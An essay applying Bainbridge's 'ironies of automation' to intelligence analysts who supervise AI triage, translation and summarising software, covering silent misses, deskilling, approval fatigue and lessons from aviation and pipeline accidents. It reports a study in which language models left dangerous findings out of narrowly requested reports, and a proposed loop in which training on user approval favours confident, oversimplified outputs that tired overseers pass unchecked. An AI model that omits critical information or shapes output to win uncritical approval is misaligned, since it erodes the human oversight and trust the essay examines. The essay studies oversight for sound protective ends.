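# The ironies of automation in supervising intelligence analysis software

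## What triage software does and what it leaves to the analyst

The phrase "ironies of automation" comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automating a job leaves people with the hardest parts while weakening the skill, attention and knowledge they need to do them. She was writing mainly about industrial control rooms. Intelligence agencies now use software to sort, translate and summarise the material they collect, and analysts who once did that work increasingly supervise the software. How far her argument applies to them depends on what their work involves and which parts they still do.

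An intelligence service finds things out for policymakers and commanders who cannot find them out for themselves. *AI and expertise*, by Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, divides this work in two. Officers collect information by recruiting sources, photographing missile sites or intercepting messages, and analysts then make sense of it. There is now so much information available that getting through it all would take millions of analysts, according to *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory.

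### From intercept to finished report

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts vast amounts of communications every day, along with signals from radars and weapons systems, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. One intercept might be a phone call in which a clerk at a foreign port complains that a cargo is late.

After a call is recorded, someone has to transcribe it, translate it and decide whether an analyst should see it. The CIA already uses AI for transcription, translation and "content triage", according to a paper from the Aspen Institute (2024). In machine triage, software decides which incoming items an analyst sees, in what order or in what summarised form. If the call ranks high, an analyst may read the transcript the same morning. Items ranked too low for anyone to read make up the discard pile.

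The analyst then reads the call alongside other items, perhaps a satellite photograph of the port and a source's claim about the cargo's contents. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, points out in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that the analyst has to weigh both how accurate the information is and how it was obtained. Software is now used in this step too for open-source material, such as news and social media. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the CIA's Osiris platform uses large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to summarise such material and answer analysts' questions about it. An analyst who works from the summary doesn't see what the software left out.

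The analyst's main job is assessment. The cargo may be late because of a storm, because of sanctions, or because it is not an ordinary cargo. To assess such possibilities, Pfaff writes, analysts detect patterns, form hypotheses, decide between competing interpretations, judge how much confidence each deserves, bring out dissent and build consensus. Dstl also distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. The right extra piece of information would solve a puzzle, such as where the cargo is now. A mystery, such as what the government that ordered it means to do in ten years, depends on human behaviour and may have no knowable answer yet. Pfaff thinks AI is well suited to filtering and translation, but she warns that generative models also propose hypotheses and so influence how analysts frame a problem before they start to assess it. She argues this from theory and offers no measurements.

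Drafting and review come last. The analyst writes the key judgments, the few sentences that state the conclusions, and colleagues and managers check the draft against tradecraft standards, the agency's rules on sourcing, expressing confidence and considering alternatives. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases they weighed are usually not passed on with the document. The discarded material usually isn't either, so a reviewer can question a weak inference in the draft but can't easily notice that a phone call never reached the analyst.

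### What is in use and what is still a plan

The uses described so far were in place by 2024. Most of what officials talked about in 2026 is still to come.

The fullest public account came from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, in a speech on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that the agency intends to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the software would not do analysts' thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timetable for adding it to all the agency's analytic platforms. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction.

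Ellis also said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. The 300 seem to include trials, since The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes them as projects the agency tested, in areas such as data processing and translation. Accounts disagree about whether a person helped write the report. Semafor says that no human took part, while the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The episode is good evidence that the CIA has tried machine drafting, but it reveals little about how much an officer checked, or could have checked, before the report went out.

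By the end of June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was speaking of "widespread adoption of AI" at the agency. His text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), does not specify which tools are widely used or how many analysts use them. Ratcliffe promises "smart risks" and experiments, with corrections along the way, and insists that only people can decide which path to follow.

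The NSA's position is similar, though its use of AI goes back further. According to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, deputy director Tim Kosiba says the agency has built AI into its systems for decades. Yet in September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that the agency was still "looking at how to use" AI to triage much more, according to Defense One. He expects tools that the agency has not yet fielded to speed up work that now takes days or weeks in the near future. Neither his reported remarks nor Ellis's included an error rate for any system.

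### Monitoring and takeover

Once software does the sorting, the analyst still has two duties, monitoring and takeover, and the phrase "human oversight" often covers both. Monitoring means checking that the software is working properly while leaving the task to it. Takeover means doing the task oneself once the software has failed or no longer fits the problem.

In the port example, an analyst is monitoring when they compare a handful of machine translations with the original recordings, or notice that the number of flagged calls has halved since last month and ask why. This requires steady attention and a good idea of what correct output looks like. If the number fell because the people moving the cargo changed their code words and the ranking no longer picks up their calls, the analyst has to take over. They must go back to the raw calls, listen to them in the original language and decide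 unaided which ones matter, which requires the sorting skill itself and current knowledge of who is talking to whom at that port.

Officials mostly describe the analyst's remaining job as monitoring. Kosiba said, in remarks reported by ExecutiveGov, that a person will always need to "double-, triple-check" model output for compliance with the law. Pfaff sees the analyst changing from the only one who makes sense of the information into an "arbiter" of what the machine produces. Some analysts told Dstl that working beside certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

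### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe this kind of sorting, whether a person or a program does it. An email filter, for example, puts some messages in the inbox and the rest in the junk folder. The signals are the messages the owner would want to read. A signal that reaches the inbox is a hit, and one that goes to the junk folder is a miss. An unwanted message in the inbox is a false alarm.

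Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are wanted. The base rate, the share of messages that are wanted, is 10%. The filter delivers 95 of the wanted messages, a hit rate of 95%, and lets through 18 of the 900 junk messages, a false-alarm rate of 2%.

Sensitivity is how well the filter, or a person doing the same job, can tell signals from noise. The standard measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

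where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For this filter d′ is 1.64 − (−2.05), or about 3.7. A filter that sorted at random would score zero.

The criterion is the amount of evidence needed before an item counts as a signal. If the owner lowers it, more messages, both wanted and junk, reach the inbox. At a hit rate of 99%, sensitivity is still 3.7, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 8.5%, and about 76 junk messages arrive instead of 18. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better sensitivity.

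Intelligence work differs from email mainly in its lower base rate, meaning that a smaller share of the items matter. Suppose the original filter screens 100,000 intercepted items, of which only 20 matter (these figures are also invented). It finds 19 and misses one, but it also passes about 2,000 items that do not matter. Fewer than one in a hundred of the items on the analyst's screen therefore matter, even though the filter's error rates have not changed.

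Each of those 2,000 false alarms appears on the screen, where the analyst can open it, see that it is useless and complain to whoever maintains the system. The single miss lies among some 98,000 discarded items. It is a silent miss, an important item that the software leaves out without any sign that something went wrong. An analyst who read 1,000 of the discarded items at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. With email, a friend eventually rings to ask why nobody replied. An analyst may not learn of the miss until the event that the message would have warned of, and perhaps not even then, if nobody goes back to look.

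Users' complaints are therefore almost entirely about false alarms. If engineers tune the filter by these complaints, they will naturally raise the criterion for flagging an item. Analysts then see fewer false alarms and are happier, but the filter misses more relevant items without anyone noticing.

### How a silent miss arises

Some silent misses are ranking errors, but others can occur in an item the software has processed competently, because of what someone asked it to do. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) studied the second kind in medicine, using 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models received every case under three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report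 only the nodule.

Under the open instruction, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked to work up the nodule, two OpenAI models mentioned it in 8% and 9% of cases, and two Anthropic models in 48% and 53%. Shin calls the difference between the open rate and the rate for the work-up request the inattentional gap, after the experiments in which people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. No model mentioned the finding under the exclusive instruction, but that result is not very informative because the instruction told them not to. The work-up result is more troubling because nothing in that request ruled out a warning. The models also completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so a supervisor who compared the output with the request would usually have found nothing wrong.

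Brevity seems to partly explain the omissions. In a further test on 24 of the cases, adding a single narrow question about the nodule cut mentions of the dangerous finding from 100% to nearly none, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With more questions, the answers grew longer and the Anthropic models began to mention the finding again, but the OpenAI models did not. Analysts want this kind of short text, aimed at a stated interest, from a summarising tool.

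How often the finding is omitted depends on the model. Among three larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5 left it out of every valid answer to the narrow requests (only nine usable pairs remained for the work-up instruction), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out nearly as often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even under an instruction that counted any such warning as a failure. Shin suspects that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers in training, though the experiments cannot confirm that.

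Shin tested radiology and driving, not intelligence reporting, using cases built from templates, and two of the tested models also scored the answers. The sizes of the gaps should therefore not be assumed to hold for intelligence reporting. But the same kind of failure could probably occur there. A model asked what an intercepted call reveals about missile parts could leave out a remark about a planned coup and still answer the question well. The effect was weaker in the driving cases, where the hazards were more conspicuous, but this offers little reassurance for intelligence work, where the detail that matters is often a passing remark.

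As a remedy, Shin also tried giving a second model the original case and the narrow report, with an open request to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It recovered the finding in all 24 cases, and raised an alert in 12% of 24 matched cases with no hidden danger. That trade-off seems worthwhile for documents an analyst has already chosen to have summarised. It seems less so for the discard pile, because the second model would have to examine every rejected item. At the same rate of false alerts, the 98,000 items in the earlier example would give the analyst nearly 12,000 more to review.

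## The case that supervising the software is harder than the work it replaced

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*, that automation often makes an operator's job harder. She called this an irony because automation is expected to make the job easier. By her argument, an analyst who supervises sorting software may have a harder job than one who sorts by hand. Most of the operators she discussed work in process plants, where they keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits, though some examples come from aircraft cockpits. She reasoned from other people's studies of operators rather than from an experiment of her own, and some steps in her argument apply to intelligence work better than others.

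### The tasks left over

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody picked these tasks because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the people who do them. The operators also have to cope with the designer's mistakes.

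Bainbridge thought that taking away the easy parts of a job could make the difficult parts harder. At the port, software can do most of the transcribing, translating and ranking of calls. The analyst is left with the calls it handles badly, such as one on a poor line in a rare dialect, or one whose meaning depends on an old quarrel between the speakers. These calls were always hard, but they used to arrive among easy ones, which kept the analyst in practice and up to date on the port's business.

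*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a control-engineering analysis of how people lose control of AI systems, examines a similar imaginary case in which an intelligence agency has legal access to the group chats of terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the chats, as an officer once would have, and flags any bomb plot to a human officer. One safeguard the paper lists is extra screening of flagged conversations before the agency acts on them. This would catch false alarms, but it would not help the officer with the hardest remaining task, noticing a plot that the agent never flagged.

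### Knowledge that needs use

The operator's remaining tasks are monitoring and taking over, and Bainbridge discusses taking over first. When experienced operators move a plant from one level of output to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Novices overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

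Bainbridge's argument about physical skill mostly doesn't apply to analysts, who don't operate controls by hand, but her argument about knowledge does. People easily recall what they use often, and she asks readers to compare this with a school subject they once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. She also argued that people develop the knowledge to handle unusual situations only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand or remember much of it.

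An analyst who has listened to the port's calls for years might know that this clerk complains about every late ship, while his colleague in the customs office never complains, so a complaint from the colleague would be significant. The analyst learned this from hundreds of dull calls rather than in a course, and a good ranking program would now discard most of those calls.

### The picture in the operator's head

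Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge stresses that they remember it as the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, not as a list of readings. For instance, they may know that a tank will be full within the hour and that a certain valve is best left alone until then. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in quickly has only minimal information to act on. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is this poor knowledge of the current situation in a person who has watched a task but not done it.

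The analyst's version consists of the explanations still open, the sources under suspicion and the call that should come next week if the sanctions explanation is right. Most of this is left out of the finished report. The Cipher Brief suggests that AI tools could record every step of the analyst's work and make the searchable log itself the product, which would help a colleague who takes over coverage of the port.

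Reading a log may not restore anyone's understanding of the situation. In a passage on computer displays, Bainbridge cites memory research by Craik suggesting that people remember information better the more they have worked on its meaning. She speculated that operators might not learn much about a plant from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking, although such a display would always help them react fast. A good machine summary of forty calls may have the same drawback.

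### Judging a better judge

Monitoring is hard to sustain, though it looks easier than takeover because the operator only has to notice a fault and call someone. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An analyst who has to tick a box beside each machine translation could presumably tick it without noticing what the translation says.

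Automatic control can also hide a failure. If a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until it no longer can. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Machine triage often fails without obvious signs. A program that shows the fifty highest-ranked calls each morning will still show fifty after smugglers change their code words, even if it now misses the important ones.

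Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in that management installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if management brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, the operator's judgment is a poor standard for checking it. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

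A triage program might rank 100,000 items by caller, place, vocabulary and past traffic. The analyst can open one item and ask whether its rank makes sense, but can't rank the other 99,999 to compare. They could instead trust none of the summaries and read every original. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

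More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on joint decisions by people and AI systems. The pair did better than the person alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was stronger. In a later experiment on medical diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied widely, so the exact effect sizes mean little for an intelligence agency. The participants also weren't watching for a breakdown, and a supervisor who overruled the software only a few times a year would do less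 harm than someone who took part in every decision.

"Impossible" is also too strong. People have long relied on others whose judgment is better than their own, and Martin describes intelligence itself as a form of delegation. A minister who can't redo an assessment can still ask where the information came from, how confident the analysts are and who disagreed, and can remember which analysts were right last time. An analyst can build up a similar record of a program's performance, but that requires finding out whether the program was right, and analysts rarely learn this about the items it discards.

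### The first supervisors and the best systems

Former manual operators usually supervise a newly automated plant. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An agency that introduces machine translation today is in the same position, because many of the people checking the output learned the language by translating. Good supervision in the first five years is therefore weak evidence that supervision will work well over the next twenty.

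The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called "perhaps the final irony". A system that breaks down every week keeps its operators in practice, since they often have to think about the process and control it themselves. Operators get little practice from a system that almost never needs them. Managers are unlikely to see the need for training, because after several years without a failure, cutting its budget looks like an obvious saving.

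Bainbridge also thought supervising automation was a bad job because it is very boring, carries great responsibility, and gives people no chance to acquire the qualities they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### Applications to analysts and AI agents

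Pfaff does not cite Bainbridge in her June 2026 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, but she shares several of Bainbridge's worries. She argues that analysts who are rushed or overloaded may accept machine-written content uncritically, and that existing policy does not explain how to prevent skills from deteriorating. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article in the same journal, warned that generative AI could reduce analysts' ability to think for themselves and become more of a crutch than a prosthetic.

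Pfaff also raises a difficulty that hardly existed in 1983, when control systems gave operators readings. A language model gives the analyst an explanation in confident, well-organised prose that resembles good analysis, and it can produce many convincing hypotheses that are wrong. An operator may at least become suspicious of an odd reading, but an analyst might see no difference between a wrong paragraph about the late cargo and a right one.

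Pfaff also asserts that AI cannot think. Her support is that a language model, if asked whether it can reason, will answer that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. That is poor evidence, because a model's description of itself depends on how its developers trained it. The claim also fits badly with the results that Margondai and colleagues review, which include a gold-medal score on new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Pfaff's warnings don't depend on the claim, though. If the software could not reason, analysts would have less trouble judging its work, because Bainbridge's problem of the better judge gets worse as the software improves.

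Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge directly to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summing up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than its user can review them. The user is supposed to police the work but also wants it finished. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). They also do less of the task themselves, so they lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad plan. They end up least prepared for rare and unfamiliar cases, where oversight matters most.

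Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the output. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without scrutiny. They present the loop as a possibility and do not show it operating in a deployed system. Analysts' complaints can similarly mislead the engineers who tune a triage filter.

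One objection they consider is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents' capabilities are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply works less well for machine triage, because a ranked list of intercepts is much like a page of search results. But someone searching the web usually knows what they want and notices when it is missing, and an analyst looking for a threat nobody has thought of yet can't check the results that way.

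Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records of what the agent did would solve the problem. They think both are necessary but not enough, because using an explanation well takes the same critical effort that people stop making.

Some of the evidence Margondai and colleagues give for mental decline is weak. They twice cite a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found reduced connectivity in those who used a language model. They note that the study had 54 participants and that a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis and reporting, and they treat it as suggestive at most. The argument about agents has firmer support in older research on automation, which covers several decades and many real accidents.

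### What later accidents upheld

Strauch's 2017 review, which shares Bainbridge's title *Ironies of Automation*, examines some of those accidents. Strauch worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he describes. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring automation.

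One cruise ship accident closely matches Bainbridge's account of takeover. The captain and a senior officer had entered the wrong sea conditions into the ship's automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on how far it could turn, which silenced the alarms and made the steering worse. They then handed over to the second mate, who knew nothing of these settings, and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the mate switched to manual steering, as operators are taught to do, and set off a series of increasingly large swings. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured.

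The bursting of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 is a closer parallel to intelligence analysis. Alarms went off almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators decided that the oil had separated into stretches with a gap between them, which can happen as a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. The remedy for a gap is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice and pushed more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same explanation. More than 17 hours passed before an employee at the site told them what had happened.

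These operators sat at desks and had most of a day to interpret ambiguous signals from a place they could not see. Even with that much time, they kept their mistaken first explanation because nothing on their screens forced them to give it up. An analyst who had decided that a storm had delayed the cargo could make the same mistake.

Strauch also finds ironies that Bainbridge did not foresee. One is that automation can hide the fact that a person was never very good at the job. In 1994 a passenger aircraft crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed two qualifying flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control airspeed, and in snow, with nothing visible outside, he concentrated on the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft could no longer fly. An analyst with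 a poor grasp of a language could likewise look competent for years if the machine translations were good.

People also don't reliably learn from these accidents. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews failed to monitor an airspeed that they wrongly believed the automation was controlling, and all three aircraft crashed or ran off the runway. The later accidents happened even though airlines everywhere could read the reports on the earlier ones. Intelligence agencies keep most of their failures secret, sometimes from each other, so they will probably find it harder to learn from one another's mistakes.

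Yet flying became safer over the same period. When Bainbridge published, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote in 2017, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash was the one in 2013. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training, and also mentions systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. So automation can make supervisors' jobs harder and still prevent far more disasters than it causes. Strauch chose his accidents to illustrate the ironies, so they can't show how often the ironies cause harm.

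Machine triage may bring a similar overall gain. But aviation improved partly because crashes are always noticed, so investigators could study each one. When triage software misses something and nobody notices, investigators have nothing to start from.

### People as faulty parts

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise the whole field to which Bainbridge's paper belongs. Human factors studies how people work with machines and how to design that work. They trace its outlook to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 proposed comparing people with machines to decide which should perform each function. Engineers made the comparison on terms that suited machines, so people were judged to be slow, variable and unreliable parts. The field has since tried to correct people through training, procedures, design and automation.

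Hollnagel and Dekker think that this variability keeps systems running. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, which always differs from the work people actually do, and people adapt to make up the difference. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of operating rooms that had received a new patient monitoring system. Before each operation, technicians followed an elaborate routine to assign cables, labels and channels so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though technicians had to set it up again every time.

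They also point to a common assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can replace a person in one part of a system without changing the rest. Suppose an agency replaces a translator with a program that translates equally well. The translator used to mention in passing that the clerk sounded frightened. The program doesn't make such remarks because nobody had listed them as part of the job.

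This criticism applies less to Bainbridge than to some of her successors. She described the limits of human attention, but she also valued operators' intelligence, and thought it ironic to train them to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps in those instructions. Hollnagel and Dekker add a good reason to study how analysts already work around bad software before deciding what they can't do. But people can adapt only to problems they can see, as the operating teams could, and analysts can't see when the software misses something without warning.

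### Whether the comparison with control rooms holds

Several writers have applied the ironies of automation to office work. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies them to user interface designers, on the grounds that AI systems still need human interaction and intervention. That is true, but different jobs need people in different ways, so it does little to show that the ironies apply to design work. Friedrichsen does ask whether the cases are too different to compare in *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts about AI agents in white-collar work.

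Bainbridge gives the best reason for doubt. She concedes at the end of her paper that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and says the difficulty is working under pressure. Earlier she notes that the right solution for a plant depends on how fast the process changes, how fast and how often it fails, and how easily people can shut it down. Some nuclear reactor failures leave operators only seconds to respond. An analyst assessing what a government will do in ten years may have weeks to reread the evidence, ring a colleague and try another explanation. If rebuilding a picture of the port takes three days, the analyst can often spare them. Her worry about people having to take over suddenly therefore applies much less to long-range assessment.

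The argument remains as strong in warning work, where the analyst is trying to discover an attack before it happens. If the cargo lands on Thursday and the analyst learns on Tuesday that the software has been missing calls, the analyst has two days to relearn the port. Other work may speed up too. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and distribution with a real-time exchange in which all three happen at once. According to The Cipher Brief, the change is uneven so far and best suits satellite imagery, intercepted signals and open sources because they are rich in data. Machine triage also suits these sources.

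Slow work can suffer in subtler ways. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the effect rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, agencies could lose the conditions behind Bainbridge's concession without deciding to give them up.

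Analysts also get worse feedback than plant operators. Operators controlling a plant by hand often see the effect of an action within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. An analyst may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and even then the answer can be unclear. If a predicted attack never comes, the analyst may have been wrong, or the warning may have led someone to prevent it. If Bainbridge is right that knowledge forms only through use and feedback, analysts probably acquire it slowly and have trouble regaining it once lost. The same reasoning suggests that some analysts never had as much reliable skill as a good plant operator, so they have less to lose through automation.

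Unlike plant operators, analysts also monitor people who may try to deceive them. People who suspect that someone is listening change their code words and spread false stories, and if they learn what a ranking program looks for, they can avoid it. Error rates that engineers measured on ordinary traffic may therefore greatly understate the errors on the calls that matter most. Human review isn't a dependable safeguard either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, cites a small study in which ten professional threat hunters, who search for signs of hackers, judged adversarial content to be genuine.

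Trained people may resist bad software better than Bainbridge's argument suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Results from ordinary volunteers may therefore exaggerate the danger for analysts. But the comparison covers only how people treat advice, not what happens to analysts' knowledge after several years of supervising software.

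The largest difference is in manual control. Operators on Bainbridge's night shift could switch their plant to manual and run it, but no team of analysts can process an agency's whole intake by hand. Analysts who take over from the software can only work through a small part of the material, such as the calls from one port. Shutting the system down doesn't help either, because the calls keep coming.

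Before machine triage, nobody read most of the intercepted material, which complicates the claim that supervising the software is harder than the work it replaced. Analysts worked on a smaller selection picked out by cruder rules, such as lists of telephone numbers. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill applies to the sorting and translating they did by hand, but not to reading 100,000 items a day, which was never a human skill. Bainbridge also cites a comparison by Ephrath and Young, in which people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. This supports using the software here, because it suggests that automation helps most when the workload is high.

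Even a small manual fallback requires enough people to run it. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department is civilian and does very different work, but an intelligence agency that cut its analysts because the software was performing well would also have too few people if the software stopped performing well.

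## The case that the software gives analysts a better job

Bainbridge compared supervising a machine with doing the same work by hand. Supporters of machine triage don't use this comparison, because no intelligence agency could do all of this work by hand. Some also argue that the analyst's remaining job is better, provided that agencies redesign it. A more radical view is that people should give up most of the checking too.

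### The material nobody would read

In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, worked out how many analysts the Air Force would need to watch all its drone video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were then filming more than 10,000 hours a month, and analysts watched all of it. Each camera covered one small area, or "spot". Watching a spot around the clock took up to 30 analysts, allowing for shifts, leave and illness. New cameras were about to film dozens of spots at once, and RAND expected the number of spots to rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts each, 3,900 spots would need 117,000 analysts, equal to a third of the active-duty Air Force.

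RAND itself called this a fictitious "scare number". Using the smallest permitted crews would roughly halve it, but the Air Force couldn't have found even that many people. The calculation also assumes that every spot needs constant watching. RAND thought the Air Force should plan around the intelligence that commanders needed rather than the number of video feeds it had to analyse.

Giving each analyst more screens would have reduced the number of analysts needed, but they would have missed more. RAND describes British experiments from the 1970s in which observers watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83–84% with four or nine, and 64% or fewer with sixteen. RAND hoped that software would eventually watch the less urgent video and alert analysts to the parts worth seeing, but judged in 2012 that the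 software was not ready.

The earlier example of 100,000 intercepted items, 20 of which matter, shows how strong the volume argument can be. The filter passes about 2,000 items to the analyst, including 19 of the 20. An analyst who read 2,000 items chosen at random would find, on average, 0.4 of the 20. Real agencies never chose at random, and a good list of telephone numbers would do much better. But triage software only has to beat the older way of choosing, which it can do even if it makes many mistakes.

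Officials and former officials describe the problem in similar terms today. *Emergent Intelligence* describes an "overwhelming influx of data" that the traditional sequence of collection and analysis was not designed for. In his June 2026 speech, published by the CIA, John Ratcliffe announced a "data sprint" to make the agency's own holdings easier to find and use, which suggests that officers have trouble using the data they already have. According to Defense One (2026), the CIA has also doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, which means more reports to read. A director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that on current trends intelligence organisations could soon need more than 8 million imagery analysts. Deloitte's *The future of intelligence analysis* (2019) repeats the figure and notes that it is over five times the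 number of Americans with top secret clearance.

Figures like these measure how much material exists, but they don't show how much of it would change anyone's mind. Deloitte also cites psychological research in which giving analysts more information made them more confident but no more accurate. Those experiments supplied two to five times as much information, and AI could supply far more.

When a pile of intercepts sits unread, everyone knows nobody has looked at it. Once software has ranked the pile, a manager may take the absence of alerts as evidence that nothing is there. The agency will probably catch more than before, but it may also be more confident that it has missed nothing. The volume argument is a convincing reason to use triage software, but it doesn't show that analysts can supervise it well.

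### An estimate of the time saved

Deloitte, a consultancy, projected that widespread use of AI could save an analyst who works with all types of sources up to 364 hours a year, or about a sixth of a full-time job.

Deloitte estimated this figure from data about tasks, not by timing analysts with and without the software. It started with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. The entry for intelligence analysts is based on very few survey responses, so Deloitte added tasks from similar jobs, such as police investigator. It divided the tasks between two typical kinds of analyst and gave each task a rough level of effort. It then used an algorithm from its earlier research on government work to estimate how far a machine could take over each task, based on how much social intelligence, creativity, and perception or manual skill the task needs.

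Such rough inputs can't support a figure exact to the hour. The model also dates from 2019, before software could draft a competent report, so it may underestimate how much of the work software could now do. The figure is best used only to support the general claim that software could do much of an analyst's weekly work.

Deloitte focused less on the hours saved than on how analysts would use them, which it called the "automation dividend". In its model, analysts spend up to 39% more time advising decision-makers and up to 58% more working with other people. In its best real example, the Associated Press found that automating routine stories about company earnings cut journalists' workload by 20%, and the stories contained fewer errors even though there were more of them. This is encouraging, but an analyst's summary of intercepted calls isn't built from published figures, as an earnings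 story is, and it doesn't have readers who quickly complain about mistakes.

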